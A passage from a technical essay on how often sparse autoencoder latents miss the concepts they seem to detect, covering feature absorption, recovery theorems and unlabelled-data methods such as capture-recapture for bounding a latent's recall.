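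Poor descriptions add to the problem. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, short texts and descriptions of latents, and had it predict which latents were active on the last token of each text. The model found only 42% of the active latents, even with descriptions based on both strong and weak activations. A model with 70 billion parameters found 44%. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still depend on the descriptions.

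The smaller model correctly identified about 90% of the inactive latents. But the dictionary had about 131,000 latents, of which only about 50 were active at a time, so a 10% error rate means that about 13,000 inactive latents were wrongly predicted to be active on each token. If someone used these predictions to decide when a latent should fire, nearly all the apparent misses would be the smaller model's mistakes.

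The usual methods for scoring a latent's description treat the latent's behaviour as correct and grade the description against it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* does this for whole texts and, in a variant called fuzzing, for marked tokens. If a text fits the description but the latent does not fire, the description's score drops, even if the latent failed to detect its concept.

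Rare latents are also hard to test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none on which it fires, and such a sample can't be used to test whether the description predicts when the latent fires. Choosing equal numbers of active and inactive examples avoids this problem but makes broad descriptions look better than they are.

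In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues guarded against several of these problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens from inside a set and 30 from outside it, and wrote a rule such as "starts with b". The outside tokens matched the inside ones in length and frequency, so a rule could not succeed just by describing common or short words. In a separate query, the model received the rule without the examples and chose which new tokens satisfied it. Zhang and colleagues note that their samples still inflated the scores of broad rules, because they contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group. For example, a rule that covers a whole set and a tenth of all other tokens has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced sample, but 0.17 on the whole vocabulary if the set makes up 1% of it. They therefore scored rules about letters on the whole test vocabulary.

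Better sampling does not help if the judge and the latent miss the same cases. Suppose a latent detects only blunt requests for harmful help, and the judge also recognises only blunt ones. The latent would appear to have perfect recall, however many indirect requests both missed. To find those requests, people would have to label some of the inputs the judge rejected.

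## What recovery theorems guarantee about missed concepts

Every test described so far depends on which texts someone tries. A theorem could guarantee that, under stated conditions, a latent activates on every input that contains its concept. The simplest such theorem takes three lines to derive, but showing that a trained SAE meets the conditions is much harder.

### A guarantee for the true dictionary

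A list of numbers is *$k$-sparse* if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. Suppose a network builds each activation as $x = Bu$, where the columns of $B$ are its feature directions, each of length 1, and the strengths $u$ are $k$-sparse. An SAE with the same dictionary $B$ proposes another $k$-sparse list, $\hat u$. If two very different lists could produce nearly the same activation, the SAE could reconstruct well and still name the wrong features. The *lower restricted isometry property* rules this out. It requires a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

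$$\lVert Bv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } 2k\text{-sparse } v$$

The condition requires that no combination of up to $2k$ feature directions comes close to cancelling out. When $k = 1$, it concerns only pairs of directions, and the largest possible $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{1 - c}$, where $c$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 therefore allows absolute similarities of up to 0.75.

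The difference $u - \hat u$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the property applies to it. If the two activations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then

$$\gamma \lVert u - \hat u \rVert \le \lVert Bu - B\hat u \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |u_i - \hat u_i| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma} \text{ for every } i$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, no strength can be off by more than 0.6. If a feature has strength 0.7, its latent has a value of at least 0.1 and therefore fires. The bound doesn't guarantee this for a feature with strength 0.5. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual limit can be lower. For example, with $k = 1$ and two directions at a similarity of 0.75, mistaking one feature for the other leaves an error of at least 66% of the missed feature's strength, so with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the SAE can't miss a feature stronger than about 0.45.

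Real reconstruction errors are far too large for this guarantee to help. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error was up to 59% as long as the activation, with the activation's length measured from the average activation. At that upper limit, even with $\gamma = 1$, the highest possible value, the guarantee would cover only a feature that supplies more than 59% of the activation's length. If an activation were made up of 300 equally strong, perpendicular features, each would supply about 6% of its length.

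### Why the guarantee does not certify a trained SAE

The derivation also assumes the SAE has the true dictionary. As derived earlier, absorption gives perfect reconstruction with fewer active latents but a wrong dictionary.

Checking the restricted isometry property doesn't reveal the problem either. In the toy example, the absorbed dictionary has directions $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Their similarity is 0.71, so $\gamma$ is 0.54, and the reconstruction error is zero. The guarantee then implies that the only possible code for the input $p + c$ has the parent latent at 0 and the child latent at 1.41. The parent latent's value of 0 is correct for this dictionary, even though the parent concept is present in the input.

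Recall was 80% in that example, but it could take any value. If every word that starts with S had its own absorbing latent, the general latent would never fire, and reconstruction would still be perfect. Reconstruction error and sparsity alone therefore put no bound on misses.

The ambiguity also arises outside SAEs. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with only two observations, $u$ and $v$, each seen half the time. One explanation is that concept $a$ is present in three-quarters of cases and produces $u$ two-thirds of the time, while concept $b$ always produces $v$. Another is that each observation has its own concept, present half the time. A detector that fires on $u$ and not on $v$ has a recall of 67% for $a$ under the first explanation and 100% for $u$'s concept under the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish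 the two explanations, because both give $u$ and $v$ equal probability.

Theorists avoid this problem by restricting the explanations they allow. Squires and Ravikumar show that their example is ruled out if each combination of concepts produces exactly one activation and no two combinations share one. The data then determine the concepts up to a reversible recoding. But absorption is a reversible recoding, since the values of the two absorbed latents determine whether the parent and child are present. Ruling out absorption requires further assumptions about how features occur together and how strong they are.

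### The recovery principle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly $Az(x)$. The matrix $A$ has $M$ feature directions as its columns and satisfies the lower restricted isometry property, and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero strengths, all positive.

Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. If every set of $K$ features occurs, in sufficiently varied strengths, such a dictionary needs at least $K$ active latents per input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. A dictionary with exactly $M$ latents and $K$ active per input must be the true one, apart from the order of the latents.

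Hierarchies break the condition because a child feature never occurs without its parent. In the toy example, the absorbed dictionary describes every input with one active latent where the true dictionary needs two. The theorem would rule this out if the features occurred in all combinations.

Real dictionaries are too small and reconstruct imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. It concerns a dictionary of $m < M$ latents, with $K$ allowed to be active, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the total prevalence of all features after the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

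$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. To recover a feature's activations means that some latent $j$, with some threshold $\tau$, detects the feature with an F1 above a chosen level $\eta$:

$$F_1\big(z_i > 0,\ \hat z_j > \tau\big) > \eta$$

The guaranteed F1 above 0.9 limits how often the feature is missed, because it implies a recall above about 82%. The theorem also guarantees a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above $\eta$ to the feature. Both guarantees require that no feature always accompanies another, that exactly $K$ features are present in each input, and that their strengths cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

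If a feature's prevalence is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$. This resembles Anthropic's finding that a concept needs a frequency of about one over the number of alive latents. The number of features the theorem covers then grows with $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number.

### How the proof works

The proof first shows that if the dictionary accurately reconstructs everything that some set of $K$ features can produce, then one set of $K$ latents spans nearly the same space. This needs proof because the SAE could use different latents for different strengths of the same features. The restricted isometry property prevents the best latents from changing much between nearby activations, so a single set is enough to reconstruct every activation in some region.

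The next step compares sets of features that share only feature $i$. The matching sets of latents share only one latent, which is the latent for $i$.

To bound its misses, Peng and colleagues use the $\varepsilon/\gamma$ argument again. They show that

$$1 - F_1 \le \frac{1}{p_i}\left(\beta + \frac{4E}{(\gamma\tau)^2}\right) + 8Kc_+\,\frac{\tau}{\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability of a set of features that the dictionary reconstructs badly, $E$ is the average squared error, and $c_+$ limits how tightly the strengths can cluster. The last term accounts for inputs where the feature is present but the latent's value is too low to pass the threshold. The other two terms are divided by prevalence, so a rare feature needs a proportionally smaller error.

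The proof gives no useful numbers for real dictionaries. Its constant $C$ exceeds $(8K)^{K-1}$, which is more than $10^{380}$ for $K = 128$. Since no prevalence can exceed 1, the theorem then applies only if the dictionary has room for practically every feature. Peng and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the bound is true, but they think it is loose because their simulated SAEs recovered far more features than it guarantees. The theory is more useful for making predictions.

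### Parents and children

A third theorem covers hierarchies made up of families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child appears whenever the parent does. If a family is common enough compared with the families left out, the dictionary has a latent with high F1 for the parent and one for each child.

The theorem doesn't guarantee their directions, because

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

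For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the right-hand side is an equally good description that gives the child a different direction, and each latent fires on the same inputs as before.

Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. With $\lambda = -1$, the child latent points along $a_c + a_p$, and the parent latent must equal $z_p - z_c$. If the parent has strength 0.3 and the child 0.8, that value is −0.5, but latents can't be negative, so the absorbed dictionary reconstructs the input badly. The theorem guarantees such inputs by assuming that parent and child occur in every combination of strengths. In the toy example, the two were always equally strong, so the parent latent's value was zero and absorption caused no error.

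The theorem therefore covers "short" and "starts with S" only if the ratio of their strengths varies freely inside the model. If "short" is always about eight times as strong as "starts with S", absorption does not increase reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes that using fewer than $K$ latents does not improve the SAE's training objective, whereas an L1 penalty favors using fewer.

### Three tests of the theory

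Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model. The number of latents active per input, $k$, was 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those of up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

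The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the features that smaller ones recover. Two latents count as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents had a match in every larger dictionary. At 32,768 latents, the shares were 48.5% and 38.9%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But even when only the random seed changed, just 54.5% of Gemini latents had a match at 32,768 latents, which means that many latents in large dictionaries still depend on the seed.

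Matching directions is weak evidence about misses. Absorption changes when the parent latent fires but not its decoder direction, so an absorbed parent latent would still count as persistent. Peng and colleagues also compared activations, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted at 4,096. Latents can meet this threshold and still miss many cases. If one latent fires on every case of a rare concept, and its match fires equally strongly on only half of them, their correlation is still about 0.71.

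Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the features common to both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of five training sets. By comparison, at most 15% of directions matched, with a median of 1%, when they came from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. SAE latents therefore reflect more than the particular training data. Two training sets could still produce the same absorbed latents, since "short" starts with S in both.

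The remaining prediction directly concerns misses: a large enough dictionary has latents for both parents and children. Using labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species, Peng and colleagues picked the best latent and threshold for each category on half of the data and measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

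Some general latents vanished and came back. The table shows the recall of the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" on words with four different beginnings.

| Words starting with | 512 latents, $k = 32$ | 2,048 latents, $k = 32$ | 131,072 latents, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their decoder directions contained part of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a parent feature, "pet", and two child features, "cat" and "dog". With one latent for all three features, the SAE learns a mixture that fires on both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on both. With three, it can give each feature its own latent, so a "pet" latent again fires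 on both animals.

### Does a larger dictionary bring general latents back?

The studies of absorption described earlier found the opposite trend, with more absorption in larger dictionaries.

The active budget probably explains much of the difference. Between 512 and 2,048 latents, $k$ stayed at 32 and the "a" latent lost most of its recall, as expected from the absorption studies. Its recall recovered in a dictionary 64 times as large, but that dictionary also had four times the active budget. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$, the dip in F1 disappeared. They conclude that too small a budget may be the main cause of the lost parents. Their control included dictionaries smaller and larger than 2,048 latents, but not that size itself, where recall had been so low.

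Their simulations support this. With eight features per input and $k = 8$, comparing latents by their activations showed that more than 90% had a match in every larger dictionary. Setting $k$ far too low damaged the activation patterns more than the directions.

This fits the finding that absorption falls as L0 rises, and the argument that L0 is too low in most public SAEs. It gives little support to the idea that making an SAE larger is enough to fix absorption. In the original toy model of absorption, the SAE had exactly as many latents as features, and the parent latent still failed to fire because leaving it off made the activations sparser.

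Peng and colleagues embedded each word on its own as a single vector, whereas the absorption studies read a language model's internal activations at a word inside a prompt. Peng and colleagues call tests on such activations a natural next step. Until someone runs those tests, users of public dictionaries should expect wider dictionaries to have less reliable general latents unless the active budget is larger too.

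### Misses when the directions are right

Even a dictionary with perfect directions can miss concepts. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study features that occur independently, each absent with probability $S$. The directions in each group form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as they do in small networks with superposition. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are an optimal solution for an SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, has no offsets and minimises only reconstruction error.

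Suppose one feature points along the first axis with strength 0.5, and two others point in opposite directions along the second axis with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite features mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The third feature is missed despite its strength of 0.8. If three features instead point toward the corners of an equilateral triangle with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents have values of 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are missed.

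No detector could do better on the opposite pair. The same activation would arise if the second feature had a strength of 0.2 and the third were absent, so the network has lost the information needed to distinguish the two cases. The restricted isometry property fails because equal amounts of two opposite directions sum to zero, which makes $\gamma$ zero.

Interference in this model can only lower a latent's value. It therefore causes misses but never false positives, so precision stays perfect while recall falls.

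Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE fully recovers all features as $S$ approaches 1, when almost no input contains more than one feature. They conclude that SAEs generally fail unless features are extremely sparse. This holds for recovering exact strengths, but detecting whether a feature is present requires less sparsity. In an opposite pair with continuously varying strengths, a latent misses its feature only when the other feature is present and at least as strong, which happens in a share $(1 - S)/2$ of the inputs that contain the latent's feature. That is 10% if each feature is absent 80% of the time, and 0.5% if each is absent 99% of the time. Larger groups interfere more. Because the features are independent, the model contains no hierarchies, so any misses from absorption would add to these.

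### Provable recovery when features rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a particular training method finds the true features. They assume that each input contains only a few of the $n$ features and that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The strictest condition is that, among the inputs that contain any one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

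Under such conditions, the data determine the features up to order, scale and splitting. Allowing for splitting matters for detection because a dictionary that divides a concept among several latents counts as correct, even though each latent may have low recall for the whole concept.

Their training theorem also assumes that the directions are random and that all features are about equally common. It applies to a simplified SAE in which a fixed negative offset makes each latent fire on a set share of inputs. Under these conditions, after a fixed number of training steps, every feature has at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it. With three equally strong features per input and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, the formula requires about a million latents per feature. Chen and colleagues simulated SAEs with only eight latents per feature and still recovered most features when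 they rarely occurred together, because in practice, when one latent learns a feature, this steers the others toward different features.

The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter for recovery itself, not only for the proof. In simulations, recovery fell sharply near $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0625 for 256 features. A parent feature is present 100% of the time that its child is, which is 16 times that limit. The theorem therefore excludes the parent-child structure that leads to absorption. Its requirement of equal frequency also excludes concepts that are much rarer than the rest.

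### Agreement between training runs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aim to make SAEs identifiable, by which they mean that two independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can measure this without knowing the true features.

Two SAEs can have the same dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents on the same input. For example, suppose the dictionary has four directions in a plane, two along the axes and two slanted between them. If latents may take negative values, either pair can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly, so one SAE could use the axis pair and the other the slanted pair. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

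Real SAEs show a similar gap. On activations from Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, matched latents from two runs of an ordinary TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the overlap between the active sets (latents active in both runs divided by those active in either) was only 0.40, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63.

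Their theorem gives conditions under which the runs must agree:

- Both SAEs have a small reconstruction error on practically every input.
- The latents that fire on any two typical inputs have directions that satisfy a restricted isometry property together.
- No two latents always fire together, and each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs have in common.
- The values of the active latents vary freely enough.

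The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

An absorbed dictionary can meet these conditions. Suppose the parent and child in the toy example always rise and fall in strength together. The absorbed dictionary then needs only one active latent per input, reconstructs perfectly and meets every condition. Two such SAEs would agree completely yet miss the same 20% of the parent's cases. The faithful dictionary fails the third condition, because its child latent never fires without its parent latent. Nelson and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that an SAE has found the true concepts.

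The four sets of results assume and conclude quite different things.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child features | Covered if their strengths vary freely | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed, but the runs may agree on absorption |
| Frequency of features | Must exceed a multiple of everything left out | All equal | All about equal | No minimum |
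| What the theorem guarantees | One latent detects the feature with high F1 | Exact strengths, as features become extremely sparse | One latent points along each feature | Two runs give nearly the same latents and values |

### Which assumptions unlabelled data can check

Reconstruction error and the number of active latents are easy to measure, but the number of features in an input is not. The theorem on agreement also needs the error to be small on nearly every input, not just on average. As described earlier, the similarity of decoder directions can reveal an active budget that is much too low. Consistent with this, the median similarity between Gemini latents for prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents and $k = 64$ to 0.008 with 131,072 latents and $k = 128$.

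Checking the full restricted isometry property is computationally infeasible, because it covers every possible combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues instead check the combinations that actually occur. If $G$ is the table of cosine similarities among $s$ latents, they compute

$$R = \frac{\text{tr}(G^2)}{s} - 1$$

which is zero when the directions are all perpendicular. For an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, it was 0.18. Adding a penalty for high values reduced it from 0.18 to 0.11 in an SAE that allows negative latent values.

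For two latents, $R$ is the square of their cosine similarity. In the toy example, the absorbed pair scores 0.5 and the faithful pair scores 0, so $R$ distinguishes them. But the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, which gives a score of about 0.014. Strong absorption can therefore occur even when the score is nearly perfect.

Researchers can also count how often latents fire together, but the recovery theorems' assumptions are about features, not latents. Absorption distorts this count, since a parent latent and an absorbing child latent never fire together even though the parent concept is present whenever the child concept is. For some pairs of concepts, no data is needed to see that Chen and colleagues' limit on co-occurrence is false, because one concept implies the other, as "short" implies "starts with S" and Croydon implies London.

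Nobody can directly test the postulate that activations are exact sums of a few features, because nobody has the true dictionary. Unlabelled text and several training runs are enough to test two of its predictions, that latents persist in larger dictionaries and that they recur across training data. But Peng and colleagues needed labels to find that the "a" latent missed three-quarters of the words starting with "ab".

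## What unlabelled data can and cannot bound

The recovery theorems would bound the rate of misses if someone could check their assumptions. A more modest approach is to set aside the network's features and treat a latent as a detector with an unknown error rate. Medical researchers and ecologists have long had to estimate such rates without knowing which patients are ill or how many animals there are, and some of their methods also apply to latents.

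### Two concepts that fit the same data

Suppose a latent fires exactly when a text mentions one of the 12 inner London boroughs. Its recall for "mentions an inner London borough" is 100%. If no text mentions more than one borough and all 32 come up equally often, its recall for "mentions a London borough" is 12/32, or 37.5%. The texts, activations and firings are the same in both cases. Any method that estimates recall from these alone gives the same answer for both concepts, so it is wrong by at least 31 percentage points for one of them.

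The same argument works for any latent that leaves some inputs silent. Let $h$ be the share of inputs on which the latent correctly fires, and $\pi$ the concept's prevalence, so that recall is $h/\pi$. Now widen the concept to include some further silent inputs, which make up a share $d$ of all inputs. Recall falls to

$$\frac{h}{\pi + d}$$

and nothing in the unlabelled data changes. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the data never include the concept's definition. A theory of the network's features helps only if one also assumes that the concept matches one of those features.

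A name does narrow the concept down, but applying the name to an input is the same as labelling it.

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) make the same point about classifiers in general: without assumptions, the correct label for a given input could be anything. Labels from a different source of text don't remove this problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider the case where one source has labelled data and a new source has only unlabelled data. They prove that these data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source only if the assumptions about what changed also determine how likely each label is for each new input.

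Their argument carries over to recall. Suppose half the messages in a labelled collection are blunt and half are veiled. Of the blunt ones 80% are harmful, and of the veiled ones 20%. A latent that fires on exactly the blunt messages has a recall of 80%. In a new, unlabelled collection, only 26% of the messages are blunt. Two explanations fit:

- Blunt and veiled messages are as likely to be harmful as before. Then 36% of the new messages are harmful, and recall is 58%.
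- Harmful messages are as likely to be blunt as before, and so are harmless ones, but harmful messages are rarer. Then 10% of the new messages are harmful, and recall is still 80%.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, which estimates accuracy from how confident a classifier is on the new data. Its errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, but they stress that it must fail for some kinds of change in the data. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare concepts. If one input in a thousand contains the concept, a latent that never fires is 99.9% accurate.

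### What firing rate, prevalence and precision imply

Let $q$ be the share of inputs on which a latent fires. The inputs that both contain the concept and activate the latent cannot outnumber either group, so their share is at most the smaller of $q$ and $\pi$. It is also at least $q + \pi - 1$, because two groups that add up to more than all the inputs must overlap. Dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{q + \pi - 1}{\pi}\right) \le \text{recall} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{\pi}\right)$$

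If a concept has a prevalence of 0.001 and a latent has a firing rate of 0.0006, the latent's recall is at most 60%, because it doesn't fire often enough to catch more. The lower limit is zero, since the latent may fire only on inputs without the concept. For a rare concept, the lower limit rises above zero only if the latent fires on nearly every input. We can therefore conclude from prevalence and firing rate that a latent misses many cases, but usually not that it catches any.

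If we also know the latent's precision $r$, the earlier formula gives its exact recall, $rq/\pi$. If precision is 90%, recall is $0.9 \times 0.0006 / 0.001$, or 54%. In a million inputs, the latent fires 600 times, 540 of them correctly, and misses 460 of the 1,000 cases. About 140 labelled firings are enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points.

Estimating recall still requires knowing the prevalence. If we know only that prevalence is between 0.0008 and 0.002, recall could be anywhere from 27% to 68%. Epidemiologists sometimes know how common a disease is from other work, but nobody has such figures for how often people disguise a harmful request to a chatbot. If the prevalence were 0.001, labelling 100,000 random inputs would find about 100 cases, and recall could still be anywhere from about 45% to 67%.

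### Ceilings from confirmed misses

A minimum for prevalence is easier to establish than a maximum, because every confirmed case counts towards it. Suppose a keyword search or a second latent finds 200 cases that the first latent missed in the same million inputs. Together with the 540 the first latent found, that makes at least 740 cases, so the first latent's recall is at most 540/740, or 73%. The search doesn't have to be representative or thorough. Finding more missed cases would lower this maximum further, but no search of this kind can establish a minimum for recall.

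Logical relations between concepts can also reveal misses. When several classifiers' predictions break a known rule, at least one of them must be wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines this fact with the idea that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right. On four real datasets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

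A parent and child concept provide such a rule. If the "short" latent fires and the "starts with S" latent doesn't, one of them is wrong. The SAE studies covered here don't estimate recall this way, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a parent latent fires correctly on 540 inputs, and latents for its child concepts fire on 300 inputs where the parent latent doesn't. If the child latents are right on 95% of those 300, the parent latent has missed at least 285 cases, and its recall is at most 65%. This estimate requires knowing which latents represent children of the concept, and it omits cases absorbed by latents that haven't been identified.

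### Estimating errors from agreement

Statisticians compare several detectors whose mistakes are unrelated to get an estimate rather than only a ceiling. Two detectors are *conditionally independent* if, once you know whether an input contains the concept, knowing whether one fires doesn't help predict whether the other does.

The simplest case has no false positives. Suppose detector A fires on 600 inputs, detector B on 500, and both on 400. B's 500 inputs are all true cases, and under conditional independence A is as likely to fire on them as on any other true cases. A fires on 400 of the 500, so its estimated recall is 80%. The estimated number of true cases is 600/0.8, or 750, of which the two detectors together have found 700. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are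 missing from official registers.

Two detectors are no longer enough if they can produce false positives. Their firings give three independent numbers (how often A fires, how often B fires and how often both fire), but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each detector's recall and false alarm rate. With three detectors, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to solve these equations. Let $J_i$ be detector $i$'s recall minus its false alarm rate. Under conditional independence, the concept is the only thing that connects the firings of two detectors, so their covariance is

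$$C_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j$$

Covariance measures how much more often two detectors fire together than they would by chance, and it needs no labels. Combining three covariances leaves only the first detector's errors and the prevalence:

$$J_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}\;\pi(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{recall}_1 = q_1 + (1-\pi)J_1$$

If the prevalence is known, this gives the recall. If it isn't, the corresponding covariance of all three detectors together, $C_{123}$, supplies the missing equation:

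$$\frac{C_{123}}{\sqrt{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}} = \frac{1 - 2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

This last step needs the stronger assumption that the three detectors are independent as a group, not only in pairs. The equations also don't determine which of the two classes is the concept and which is its absence, so Jaffe and colleagues assume that most of the detectors are better than chance.

Steinhardt and Liang extended the approach from yes-or-no predictions to graded scores. Their method replaces the three detectors with three conditionally independent parts of the input. It works however much the new data differ from the training data, provided the independence holds. It needs more data as the rarest class gets rarer, which is a drawback for rare concepts.

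A second population can replace the third detector. Hui and Walter's method, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies to blood tests, uses two tests in two populations with different prevalence. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, but only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. For a latent, the populations might be medical text and general text. The assumption looks doubtful in that case, because medical text discusses diseases at length while general text may only mention them in passing, and a latent is likely to miss more of the passing mentions.

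### When detectors miss the same cases

Suppose the example with 600, 500 and 400 firings really has 1,000 cases. A's recall is then 60%, not 80%.

| | Both fire | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cases | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| True cases | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Only the last column differs, and nobody can observe it without labels. These numbers could arise if 750 of the cases were blunt and 250 veiled. Suppose A fires on 80% of the blunt cases and B on 67%, independently of each other, and neither fires on any veiled case. The estimate of 80% is then exactly right for blunt cases but doesn't measure recall on veiled ones. The same firings would also fit 5,250 veiled cases instead of 250, which would make A's overall recall 10%.

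A third detector would expose the problem only if it caught some of the veiled cases. If it missed all of them too, the three detectors could look perfectly independent. Researchers who count diseases and accidents have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether some sources are dependent always requires another one. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the view that the independence assumption can't be tested directly.

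Steinhardt and Liang also discuss this problem. Their example is the digit 4, which people write in several styles, so detectors may all fail on the same one. They propose treating each style as its own class and requiring independence only within each class. This works if the detectors' outputs are detailed enough to tell the classes apart. It fails for veiled requests that every detector scores as low as ordinary text.

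We can sometimes tell at least the direction of the error. Two registers may tend to record the same cases, for instance because severe cases are more likely to reach both. The method then underestimates the number of cases and overestimates how complete the registers are, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, uses an estimator that gives only a lower bound on the number of cases, because the researchers expected mild cases in older patients to escape detection. If two latents' misses are positively correlated, their overlap likewise gives an upper bound on recall. In the example, A's recall would then be at most 80%.

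Latents from the same dictionary can have the opposite problem. In the toy example of absorption, the parent latent has a recall of 80% but never fires together with the child latent, so treating the two as independent detectors of the parent would give an estimated recall of 0%. A TopK dictionary also limits how many latents can be active at once, so one latent firing can keep another from firing. Comparing latents from separate dictionaries therefore makes more sense.

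*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* tested the independence assumption on simulated patients. When the tests' errors were not independent, assuming they were gave biased estimates and unreliable error margins, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. This suggests that when a language model judges which texts contain a concept, researchers should treat it as another fallible detector instead of taking its answers as labels.

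### Do different seeds give independent detectors?

An obvious way to get separate detectors is to train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the resulting dictionaries differ a great deal. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

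Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Training an SAE with a second seed can therefore reveal features that the first one missed, which makes it a useful check.

But SAEs can find different latents without making independent mistakes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. If every latent had the same 75% chance in each run, nearly all of them would reappear in 60% to 90% of the runs. Instead, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and 10% in at most 5%, so the chance of reappearing differs greatly between latents.

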